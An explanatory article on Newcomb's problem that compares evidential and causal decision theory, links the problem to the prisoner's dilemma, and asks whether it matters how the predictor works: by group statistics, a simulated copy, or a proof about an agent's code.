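# Newcomb's Problem and What the Predictor Computes

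## Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma and the ways a predictor can work

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. A predictor forecasts what you will do, sets out prizes according to the forecast, and then lets you choose. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, thought up the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it through a mutual friend at a cocktail party, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts, and published it in 1969. Philosophers still disagree about the answer, and have mostly argued over which general theory of choice is right. Many versions describe the predictor only as very good at predicting, but it could work in several quite different ways, and some writers think the right choice depends on which. The same issue arises in the prisoner's dilemma, a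 game in which two people choose separately, because if the other player thinks as you do, their choice is in effect a forecast of yours.

### The two boxes

One box holds $1,000, and a second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only the second ("one-boxing"). A predictor, which many later writers call Omega, has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the second box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. In Nozick's version, it also leaves the second box empty if it expects you to leave the choice to chance, such as by tossing a coin. You know all these rules and have great confidence in the predictor.

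Most versions now put the $1,000 in a transparent box and the possible million in an opaque one. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) notes that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's 1969 version and that the change does not affect the structure of the case.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
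| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

There is a good argument for each choice. The argument for taking only the opaque box is that people who do so almost always find a million dollars in it, while people who take both boxes almost always leave with $1,000. But the predictor has already made its prediction, so you get $1,000 more by taking both, whether or not the million is there. In the lectures *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, Nozick says the task is to pick a side and also to find exactly what is wrong with the losing argument.

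*Scientific American* published the puzzle in July 1973, and readers' letters about it went to Nozick for comment. Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* gives Nozick's tally. In the first 148 letters that tried to resolve the paradox, 89 writers favoured taking one box, 37 favoured taking both, 5 proposed some way of cheating, and 17 rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory.

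### Evidential and causal decision theory

Each argument is based on a theory. Both theories use expected value, the average of an act's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. They differ in which probabilities they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. You suppose that you have taken one box, ask how likely the million is on that supposition, and then do the same for two boxes. Let R be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice actually made. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, assumes for simplicity that R is the same for people who take one box and people who take two, and that value is proportional to money. The expected values are then:

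- One box: 1,000,000R
- Both boxes: 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − R)

With R at 0.9, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing is worth more whenever 2,000,000R exceeds 1,001,000, or R is above 0.5005, so the predictor only needs to be slightly better than a coin toss.

The threshold is so low because $1,000 is so little compared with a million. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, the philosopher David Lewis (1979) shows that, in general, EDT favours one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger. Nozick instead fixes the accuracy and varies the smaller prize, which is visible. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, an EDT agent takes only the opaque box until the visible prize reaches $980,000. He observes that few one-boxers are comfortable turning down a visible $900,000, and that few two-boxers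 would insist on both boxes for one extra dollar. He concludes that nobody fully trusts the argument they started with.

Neal adds that the probabilities in this calculation must be your own, given everything you know, and not just the predictor's accuracy across the general public. If you know something about yourself, or about how the predictor works, that changes how likely the predictor is to be right about you, then R is the wrong number to use in the formula.

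Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Your choice cannot reach back and alter what is in the opaque box, so CDT uses a single probability that the million is there, whichever act you are considering. Call it p. The two sums are:

- One box: 1,000,000p
- Both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Two-boxing wins by $1,000 for every value of p. R does not appear at all, so better prediction makes no difference to the recommendation.

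This is a case of dominance. One act dominates another when it gives a better result in every possible state of the world. Dominance reasoning is easy to misuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study for an exam, because the effort is wasted whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. Dominance reasoning is safe only if the state is independent of the act, and the two camps disagree about what kind of independence is needed. One requires only that the act not cause the state, while the other also requires that the act give no evidence about the state.

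The way you draw the table can hide this disagreement. Schmidtz and Wright keep the boxes and the four payoffs the same, but sort the payoffs into columns headed "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". If the predictor is correct, two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If the predictor is mistaken, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Neither act dominates in this table, because each pays more in one of the columns.

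Nozick supports the causal reading with a story about a man who does not know which of two men is his father. Only one of them carried a gene that kills people in their mid-thirties and also gives them a taste for scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to take up baseball for that reason, since the son's parentage was settled long ago and his career has no effect on it. If he is right, we have no reason to choose an act because it is evidence of a good outcome it cannot influence, and the million in the opaque box looks like such an outcome. Nozick cautions that whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might also be a reason for deciding them differently. One difference is that only the predictor tries to work out what the person will do.

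Writers disagree about how accurate the predictor must be for the problem to be interesting. Nozick thought that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and points out that many later writers consider 90% enough. On the arithmetic alone, EDT and CDT conflict at any accuracy above 0.5005.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, which is older than Newcomb's problem, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game with this structure a hundred times in a row in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences.

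Lewis rewrote the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's prizes. Each player can defect by taking $1,000 or cooperate by declining it. Each player receives $1 million if the other declines the $1,000.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $1,000,000 each | You $0, other $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You $1,001,000, other $0 | $1,000 each |

Your own payoffs are the same as in the Newcomb table, with the other player's choice in place of the prediction. Lewis argued that the two problems are the same. Defection dominates, so a CDT agent defects. An EDT agent considers how likely the other player is to match its choice, and cooperates if that probability is above 0.5005. The probability may well not be that high with a stranger, but it is close to 1 with someone who reasons exactly as you do.

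### Algorithms, source code and proofs

Two of the predictors described below use information about the agent's internal workings. An agent's algorithm is the procedure that takes its information and goals and returns a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) call this a decision function in *Functional Decision Theory*. The same procedure can be carried out by physically different systems. They compare this to two pocket calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, which give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048 if both work properly.

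Source code is an algorithm written as text that a computer can carry out. Nobody has the source code of a human being, but a program's source code is a file. Anyone who has the file can run it to see what happens, or reason about it without running it.

Suppose a toy program receives a whole number, multiplies it by the next whole number, and takes one box if the result is even and both boxes if it is odd. Running it on 7 gives 56, so it takes one box, but that run only shows what the program does with 7. A proof about the code can cover every whole number, including the infinitely many that no one has run. One of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so their product is even, and the program always takes one box.

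A formal system makes this kind of reasoning mechanical. It consists of a fixed set of symbols, some starting statements (axioms), and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. A computer can check a proof, so it can also search for one. The crudest method is to go through every possible string of symbols, shortest first, until it finds a valid proof of the target statement, such as "this program, given this description of the boxes, returns one-boxing".

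The search for a proof can fail, because some true statements have no proof in a given system and no general method can work out what every program will do. A predictor that relies on proofs therefore needs a point at which it stops searching, and a rule for filling the box if it hasn't found a proof. If it does find one, its prediction about that code must be correct, provided the axioms are true and the rules are sound.

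### Four predictors with the same record

Suppose 1,000 people have played the game. Of these, 900 took both boxes and 100 took only one, and the predictor was right 900 times. Here are four ways it might have done this.

**The predictor guesses the same for everybody.** It writes down "both boxes" every time and never puts the million in the box. It is right about all 900 two-boxers and wrong about all 100 one-boxers, so its overall accuracy is 90%. But R is not 0.9, because R is accuracy given the choice made, which here is 100% for two-boxing and zero for one-boxing. An EDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, since one-boxing certainly pays nothing. Neal traces the confusion between these two measures to an earlier argument by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who read "highly accurate" as a claim about overall accuracy and concluded that the problem has no determinate answer. Neal replies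 by defining accuracy separately for each choice, so that it measures the predictor's skill and not how many people two-box.

**It uses group statistics.** Suppose 180 of the players studied a certain subject and half of them take one box, while only 10 of the other 820 players do. The predictor guesses one box for everyone who studied the subject and two for everyone else. It is right about 90 of the 100 one-boxers and 810 of the 900 two-boxers. That is 900 correct again, but this time R is 0.9, and EDT and CDT recommend different choices. This is a category predictor, which uses no information about how you in particular will reason.

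Real groups would rarely be so even. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the rest to a group in which 55% do. Guessing each group's more common choice is right for about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate for both, the predictor has to randomise, sometimes guessing one box for members of the larger group, and its accuracy is then at most 77%. Always guessing "both boxes" would be right more often, 85% of the time, with no skill at all. Neal also notes that collecting the statistics would take some deceit. What people say they would do for a hypothetical million is a poor guide to what they do, so the predictor would have to stage fake trials, with bribed witnesses vouching for its accuracy.

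**It runs a copy.** A simulating predictor builds a replica of you, puts it in front of replica boxes, and watches what it chooses. Lewis considered this the prime example of a predictive process. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or beads on an abacus, as long as its workings correspond to yours in the ways that affect the choice. It doesn't have to be perfect. A replica that makes the same choice as its original nine times in ten gives our record of 900. Neal argues that predicting people almost perfectly would require this method, and that it is beyond present technology.

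**The predictor proves a theorem about the agent's code.** This method requires players with source code, so the 1,000 players are now programs. The predictor reads each program and searches for a proof of what it will return, and may never run it. Its mistakes come from stopping the search too early or using an old version of the file. If these make one prediction in ten wrong, this predictor too has been right 900 times.

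A player who saw only the total could not tell these four predictors apart. Facing the constant guesser, the player has an easy decision because EDT and CDT agree. For the other three, accuracy given the choice can be 0.9 in every case, and then the EDT formula favors taking one box and the CDT formula favors taking both. Neither formula has a term for the predictor's method, so the method could affect the answers only through what the player knows or what the player's choice causes.

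How the predictor works may affect which choice is right. If it runs a sufficiently faithful copy of you, you might be that copy, and the copy's choice causes the box to be full or empty. If it reasons correctly about your code, the same algorithm determines both its forecast and your act. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a kind of dependence, even though neither causes the other. A predictor that uses statistics about people like you seems to have neither link to your choice. Does the right choice differ among these three predictors, and if so, what makes the difference?

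## The view that the predictor's method does not matter in itself

Many defenders of CDT and of EDT would say that the right choice does not depend on the predictor's method in itself, although they disagree about what the right choice is. Causal decision theorists point out that the predictor either filled the box or left it empty before you chose, so they think it makes no difference whether it used a questionnaire, a brain scan or a proof. Evidential decision theorists care how likely the prediction is to be right about you, given everything you know, but not how the predictor made it. On both views, the method can still matter indirectly, by affecting what your choice causes or what you know.

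### Good effects and good news

Arif Ahmed's 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* defends EDT. Weirich (2015), a review with the same title, describes the dispute as one about whether a rational choice aims for good effects or for good news. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the theory of expected value that EDT uses, saw no practical difference between the two, because you make the news by deciding, and so preferring an act amounts to preferring to hear that you have done it.

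Joyce, a causal decision theorist, distinguishes an act's value as news from its value as something to choose. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* explains that he calls the first "auspiciousness" and the second "efficacy". A two-boxer who wakes up after playing Newcomb's game and can't remember their choice should still hope to hear that they took one box, because nearly everyone who does so is rich. Joyce accepts this and thinks it explains why people feel torn. But he holds that people should always choose by efficacy, and taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor expected.

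That holds for any method, as long as the predictor has finished its work and you cannot now influence it.

EDT's indifference to the method comes with a condition. Ahmed stipulates that people who face Newcomb's problem have no evidence that sets them apart, in any relevant way, from everyone else who ever faces it. The record of past players then applies to you, however the predictor achieved it. This matches Neal's point that the probabilities must be your own, given everything you know, which Neal also puts as a formula. Let C be the event that the prediction is correct, A1 and A2 the acts of taking one box and both boxes, and B everything you know, including your private history, how your deliberation is going and whatever you have learned about the predictor's method. Your own probabilities must then satisfy:

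- Pr(C | A1 and B) = Pr(C | A2 and B) = R

A predictor can be right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers and still fail this test for you. You might have a characteristic that fewer than one person in ten shares, and the predictor's success with other people may then be weak evidence of how well it predicts you. It is harder to believe that you belong to a group of 0.01%, so it is easier to accept that an almost perfect predictor passes the test.

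### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers taunt people who take both boxes by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed turns the taunt into an argument. Everyone can see before choosing that one-boxers mostly end up richer, so causal decision theory (CDT) recommends an act that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed thinks causal decision theorists simply have an intuition that it matters what would have happened if you had acted differently, and that they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that it leaves people poorer. Schwarz examines the argument in detail in *Why ain'cha rich?*, one of a series of blog posts on Ahmed's book.

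Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replies that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million. There was no million waiting for them when they chose, because the predictor had reserved it for irrational people. As Schwarz explains, a one-boxer who gets the million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum, while a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty chose between nothing and $1,000 and took the larger. Schwarz compares this to a dinner where known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu and known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT supporters eat better, but that is no evidence for their theory. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, likewise distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions, and poses a new problem in which "Why ain'cha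 rich?" counts against EDT.

Lewis also concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept his reply. On their view of rationality, no predictor can announce that it will enrich irrational people. Suppose one tries, by convincingly promising to leave the million only for people it expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard.

- If that choice is one-boxing, one-boxers can expect the million, so EDT recommends one-boxing after all.
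- If it is two-boxing, two-boxers can expect the million as well as the $1,000, so EDT recommends two-boxing.
- If neither choice is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 and one-boxing is irrational.

Each case is contradictory, so evidential decision theorists never expect the irrational choice to pay more, while causal decision theorists have to accept that it sometimes does. Lewis called this a standoff because each side can consistently keep its view.

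EDT's followers also end up poorer in some cases. Schwarz takes an example from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether your bet will win. EDT favours the Red Sox either way, because winning $2 is better than winning $1, and losing $1 is better than losing $2. But over many games, bets on the Red Sox lose an average of 70 cents each, while bets on the Yankees, which CDT recommends, gain an average of 70 cents.

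Ahmed answers that "foreseeable" has to mean foreseeable from the evidence the agent has when choosing, and an agent who knows that the bet will win can foresee more money from the Red Sox. Schwarz objects that judging a decision rule by what its user should expect, conditional on each act, is the same as judging it by EDT. They disagree about which players to compare. Ahmed compares players who had the same information, among whom the one-boxers do better, while Schwarz compares players who had the same amount in the opaque box, among whom the two-boxers do better by exactly $1,000. Schwarz admits to having no argument for this choice that an opponent would have to accept, and thinks Ahmed has none either, in which case further plays would not settle the disagreement.

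### The friend who can see into the box

Two-boxers also use a thought experiment, which goes back to Nozick. The opaque box is open at the back, and a friend of yours sits behind it and can see inside. The friend is not allowed to speak to you, but you know they would want you to take both boxes whether they see $1 million or nothing. Two-boxers conclude that you should do what you already know your friend would advise.

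Schwarz's *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)* states the principle behind this argument: if you would prefer A to B whatever the answer to some question, you should prefer A to B before you know the answer. EDT violates this principle in Newcomb's problem. An EDT agent would take both boxes if it knew what was in the opaque box, whatever the contents, but it takes only one when it doesn't know. If it learned the contents after choosing one box, it would pay a small fee to switch to taking both.

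Ahmed offers a counterexample in which you can either buy a suit of armour before tomorrow's battle or spend the money on drink. Armour greatly improves your chance of surviving, so you should buy it. But suppose a time traveller tells you, before you decide, whether you will survive. Ahmed argues that you should then spend the money on drink, because the armour is wasted if you are going to die and unnecessary if you are going to live. If he is right, it can be sensible to ignore the advice that a better-informed adviser would certainly give you.

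Schwarz does not find this convincing. Suppose you hear that you will die, and decide to go without armour. You should then think it quite likely that you will die in an attack that armour would have let you survive, which makes your decision look like a mistake. Schwarz suspects that people will divide over the armour much as they do over the boxes. If so, the example gives two-boxers little reason to change their minds.

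### A category predictor in numbers

Neal thinks these disputes have lasted so long because people argue about predictors they cannot picture. A category predictor needs no fantastic technology, and Neal argues that you should take both boxes when you face one. (Neal's verdict is different for a predictor that simulates you.)

Take Neal's two groups again: 80% of people, of whom 5% take one box, and 20%, of whom 55% do. The predictor fills the box with probability p for members of the larger group and probability s for members of the smaller one. One-boxers in the larger group are 4% of the whole population and those in the smaller group are 11%. The corresponding figures for two-boxers are 76% and 9%. This gives:

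- Accuracy for one-boxers: (0.04p + 0.11s) / 0.15
- Accuracy for two-boxers: (0.76(1 − p) + 0.09(1 − s)) / 0.85

The predictor reaches the best equal accuracy, 0.770, by always filling the box for the smaller group (s = 1) and filling it 13.9% of the time for the larger group (p = 0.139). With 10,000 players, the results would on average look like this:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
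|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 400 | 1,100 | 1,500 |
| One-boxers who find the million | 55 | 1,100 | 1,155 (77%) |
| Average winnings of one-boxers | $139,000 | $1,000,000 | $770,000 |
| Two-boxers | 7,600 | 900 | 8,500 |
| Two-boxers who find the million | 1,053 | 900 | 1,953 (23%) |
| Average winnings of two-boxers | $140,000 | $1,001,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are richer by about $539,000 on average across the whole population, but two-boxers are richer by $1,000 within each group. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most one-boxers who win belong to the smaller group, where the predictor always leaves the million.

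Now suppose you know which group you are in and what rule the predictor uses. If you are in the smaller group, the million is there. If you are in the larger group, the probability that it is there is 0.139. Your choice gives you no further information, because the predictor looked only at your group. The expected payoffs of taking one box and taking both are therefore $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 in the smaller group, and $139,000 and $140,000 in the larger group, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Neal's requirement fails, since the probability that the prediction about you is right is no longer 0.770 for each choice. For a member of the smaller group, it is 1 if you take one box and 0 if you take both.

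Neal finds the same flaw in a story from *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hefer and Viger, 2019). On a game show, a predictor called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. She asks one contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student, which she is. The student takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. But she knew that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she could work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. Taking the $1,000 was then the right decision by either theory, although the story seems to make fun of her.

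The case is different if you know all the numbers but not your own group, which is plausible when the predictor sorts people by something like brain volume or a gene variant. You start with a 20% chance of being in the smaller group. Taking one box raises this to 73%, since 11 of every 15 one-boxers are in that group, and taking both boxes lowers it to 11%. The probability that the million is there is 0.770 if you take one box and 0.230 if you take both. Neal's requirement is met, and EDT recommends one box.

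In intermediate cases, you know your group but have no idea how often its members take one box. Your own choice is then a small piece of evidence about them, and so about the predictor's rule. Neal gives an example with two groups and an overall accuracy of 0.7. If the groups are the same size, the accuracy you should expect in your own case is exactly 0.7. If one group has 80% of the population and the other 20%, it is 0.717 for members of the larger group and 0.631 for members of the smaller. Private knowledge can also change the accuracy you should expect. In another example, the predictor's two groups are equal in size, but you have a trait, unknown to the predictor, that only 20% of people share, and the figure falls to 0.56. All of these figures are above EDT's threshold of 0.5005, so an EDT agent would take one box in every case.

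For EDT, the method matters here only through what the player knows about it. A player who learns the predictor's rule and their own group should switch from one-boxing to two-boxing, even though the predictor behaves as before. Evidential decision theorists can accept this because it follows from conditioning on everything you know. Critics find it strange that one-boxing should be rational only for people who know less.

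### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion case is much like Nozick's story of the son and the gene. You believe that smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion tends to cause both, and that smoking itself does no harm. You would enjoy smoking, but you care much more about avoiding cancer. Almost everyone agrees that you should smoke, as CDT recommends. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking is a sign that you have the lesion.

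The usual reply is the tickle defence, which Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* attributes to Jeffrey and Ellery Eells. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by making them want to. You can tell whether you have this desire, or "tickle", and if you do, it is already evidence that you have the lesion. Smoking gives you no further evidence, so EDT permits it. The player who knows their own group is in the same position.

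The defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that you know your own desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, another of Schwarz's posts, raises doubts about both. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the lesion affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does. Ahmed replies that your real choice is then whether to try to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz agrees, but is less convinced that you know your own desires. Decision theory requires agents to choose the act with the highest expected value given their beliefs and desires, which they could do without knowing what those are.

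Schwarz adds details to the case to show this. Suppose a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so overwhelming that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. Since everyone with the gene smokes, not smoking would be excellent evidence that you don't have it, so EDT recommends not smoking, even though this wouldn't protect you from anything. Schwarz is not fully convinced that the story is coherent, but argues that if it is, it counts against EDT whether or not it is realistic.

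In Neal's version, the lesion affects people's decision rule instead of their desires. Everyone wants to smoke, and everyone knows that smoking and cancer are correlated but neither causes the other, which a randomised trial has confirmed. Interviews have found no difference in desires or beliefs between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that the lesion inclines people towards a rule, such as CDT, that recommends smoking. People with the lesion have no "tickle", or telltale desire, to notice beforehand, so deciding to smoke is itself evidence of having the lesion and a higher risk of cancer.

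Eells and Ahmed both rejected this possibility. Eells argued that a common cause could change a rational person's beliefs and desires but not their decision rule. Neal replies that people who try to be rational still make mistakes, and that the long debate over Newcomb's problem is good evidence of this. Ahmed objected that a realistic lesion would also cause smoking in people who had never heard of the link with cancer, and that CDT and EDT agree about what those people should do, but there are no such people in Neal's story.

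Neal thinks you should still smoke, but admits that this is an intuitive judgement which an advocate of EDT might not share. The story is useful because it is closer to Newcomb's problem. In Newcomb's problem, too, the players all want the money and believe the same things about the set-up, so any difference in their choices must come from how they decide.

### The same prediction for everyone

In Neal's "impersonal Newcomb problem", the predictor estimates q, the proportion of the population who would take one box, instead of predicting each player's choice. If q is more than half, it puts the million in everybody's opaque box. Otherwise it leaves all the opaque boxes empty. This is like the predictor that guesses the same for everybody, except that the players don't know which guess it makes. They know only that q is either R or 1 − R.

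Suppose R is 0.8. Before choosing, you think it equally likely that q is 0.8 and that it is 0.2, and you consider yourself typical of the population. If you take one box, the probability that q is 0.8 becomes:

- (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The same reasoning gives a probability of 0.8 that the box is empty if you take both. Neal's requirement holds, even though the predictor cannot tell one person from another. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000.

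But within the population, either everyone finds a million or nobody does, and the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers. So one-boxers can't defend their choice here by asking "Why ain'cha rich?" One-boxers expect to be rich, and two-boxers poor, because each takes their own choice as a sign of what most people do.

An evidential decision theorist could still compare people across many populations of equal size, half with q at 0.8 and half with q at 0.2. Of all the one-boxers, 80% would find the million, compared with 20% of the two-boxers. This brings back the disagreement about which players to compare, but it also shows clearly that the EDT agent is responding to evidence about the kind of population they live in.

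Neal imagines that the population is the adults of Toronto, and considers what might link your choice to everybody else's. Many of them might share genes that affect how they think, or have bought the same book, or the climate might have some influence. You could never list all the possible explanations, but Neal argues that you don't need to, because taking both boxes would be the better choice whichever one turned out to be true. Neal suspects that people find this harder to see in Newcomb's problem than in the smoking case because there are so many possible causes to imagine, rather than one lesion.

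### Paying to learn your gene

Pollock (2010), in *A resource-bounded agent addresses the newcomb problem*, also argues for a form of CDT by asking how the predictor makes its prediction. As Neal recounts, Pollock supposes that the predictor looks at a gene with two variants, one common among one-boxers and the other among two-boxers. You can take a test to find out which variant you have, and so what is in the opaque box. The test is free in one version of the case and costs $500 in another. Pollock thinks it uncontroversial that you should take both boxes once you have the result, whatever it is. You should therefore take both even without the test, and it would be silly to pay $500 for it.

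Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem you face, because afterwards you know what is in the box and your choice is no longer a sign of it. The two problems can have different answers unless you assume that evidence is irrelevant without causal influence, which is the point in dispute. The same reply would work against the argument about the friend behind the box.

It commits EDT to some odd behaviour, though. Suppose half the population has each variant, the predictor's accuracy is 0.9, and agreeing to be tested is no evidence about your gene. Under EDT, one-boxing without the test is worth $900,000. If you take the test, you will take both boxes whatever the result, which is worth $501,000 on average. An EDT agent would therefore turn down the test even if it were free. Neal suggests that an EDT agent would pay for the corresponding test in the decision-rule version of the smoking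 case, but by this reasoning the agent would avoid the test there too.

Pollock's story also has a weakness, because the gene, as first told, only inclines people one way or the other until they have properly solved the problem. Someone who has solved it and takes both boxes can expect $501,000 on average, because their choice no longer reveals their gene. Neal objects that this is not a Newcomb problem, since in a Newcomb problem taking both boxes has to be a sign that the opaque box is empty. Pollock later considers a property that determines people's choices even when they deliberate rationally, and says that these people are not really choosing. Neal sees no reason why choices should become involuntary just because a predictor uses whatever causes them.

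### An experiment with an invented program

Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, tried something like a category predictor on real people. After 40 participants had answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, the experimenters told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their answers and predicted each person's final choice. Box A held 20 points, and Box B held either 250 points or nothing. Supposedly, 92% of people who took only Box B had found the 250 points, against 17% of those who took both, which would make the program 92% accurate for one-boxers and 83% accurate for two-boxers. With those figures, the expected value under EDT is 230 points for Box B alone and 62.5 for both boxes.

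Of the 40 participants, 26 (65%) took one box and 14 took both. Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxing to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence something although they don't believe they can. They had seen a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. Many people defected when they knew the other player's choice, whether it was to defect or to cooperate, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

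Neal gives several reasons why this was not a strict Newcomb problem. The program did not exist, so the participants' belief in its accuracy had no sound basis. The stakes were only about a dollar, and people may have cared about something other than the money. The session took about 40 minutes, which left little time to think. The stated accuracy also differed between one-boxers and two-boxers, though Neal considers this minor. The participants also may not have had good reason to think that the accuracy applied to them, given all they knew about themselves. Ahmed guesses that they thought the program detected their initial inclinations. In that case they already knew what it had detected and, under EDT, they should have taken both boxes. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

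Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers, with 70% accuracy for one-boxers and 71% for two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people they tested it on. But with prizes of 20 and 250 points, an honest version of the experiment would need an accuracy of only 54% for EDT and CDT to disagree.

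Later evidence suggests that some one-boxers misunderstand the set-up. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two newer studies. Most people took one box in the first study, but most took both in the second study, which did more to rule out the idea that a choice could affect an earlier prediction. This fits the causal decision theorist's suspicion that one-boxing appeals to people partly because they believe in backward causation. The studies gave less support to Joyce's account of why people take both boxes, because the two-boxers did not distinguish between what they would choose and what they would like to learn they had chosen.

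## The view that a simulated agent should take one box

Suppose you know that the predictor works by running a detailed copy of you. The copy sees what you see and thinks what you think, so you cannot tell whether you are the original or the copy. If you are the copy, the predictor has not yet decided whether to fill the real opaque box, and taking one box causes it to put the million in. CDT can then recommend taking one box without any change to the theory.

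Neal wrote a paper on this idea in the 1980s, but the journal *Mind* rejected it. He later published the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought of the idea independently and described it in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). Lewis had already considered prediction by replica, but Neal finds it strange that Lewis showed no sign of noticing that the person choosing might be the replica.

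The argument also changes what you should expect to hear from the friend who can see into the box. If you are the copy, the friend may not be there. Neal adds that a friend who was there and understood the situation would tell you to take only one box.

### The payoffs when you might be the copy

Neal sets out the payoffs for the four situations you could be in. All the money goes to the original, because the copy's boxes are only part of the simulation.

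| | You are the original; the copy took one box | You are the original; the copy took both | You are the copy; the original will take one box | You are the copy; the original will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

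Neither act dominates. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 if you are the original, and taking one is better by $1,000,000 if you are the copy. Neal assumes that you consider these equally likely. Under CDT, the advantage of taking one box is then:

- 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

R does not appear in this sum, because your choice makes the same difference whatever the other "you" does.

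EDT also takes account of what your choice tells you about the other "you", who chooses as you do with probability R. Weighting the four payoffs in each row accordingly gives:

- One box: 0.5R × 1,000,000 + 0.5(1 − R) × 0 + 0.5R × 1,000,000 + 0.5(1 − R) × 1,001,000
- Both boxes: 0.5(1 − R) × 1,001,000 + 0.5R × 1,000 + 0.5(1 − R) × 0 + 0.5R × 1,000

These simplify to 1,000,000R + 500,500(1 − R) and 1,000R + 500,500(1 − R), so one-boxing is better by 999,000R. It is therefore better for any R above zero, whereas in the ordinary problem EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.5005. The threshold disappears because a copy that takes one box causes the million to be put in the real box, even if the original then chooses differently.

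When R is close to 1, the advantage of taking one box is about twice as large under EDT as under CDT. Neal explains that CDT measures the effect of just one of you, the original or the copy, taking one box. If both take one box, the original ends up with $999,000 more than if both take two, which is twice the $499,500 advantage under CDT.

Since the two theories agree here, Neal concludes that this case cannot directly show which is right. But Neal argues that only simulation could predict people almost perfectly. If so, CDT also recommends one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor, so the strong appeal of one-boxing there is no evidence for EDT, and EDT loses one of its main attractions.

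### How likely it must be that you are the copy

CDT can recommend one box even when you are probably not the copy. Let c be the probability that you are the copy. CDT recommends one box whenever 1,000,000c is greater than 1,000(1 − c), or when c is above 1/1,001 (about 0.001). Like EDT's threshold, this depends on the size of the visible prize. If the transparent box held $900,000, c would have to be above about 0.47.

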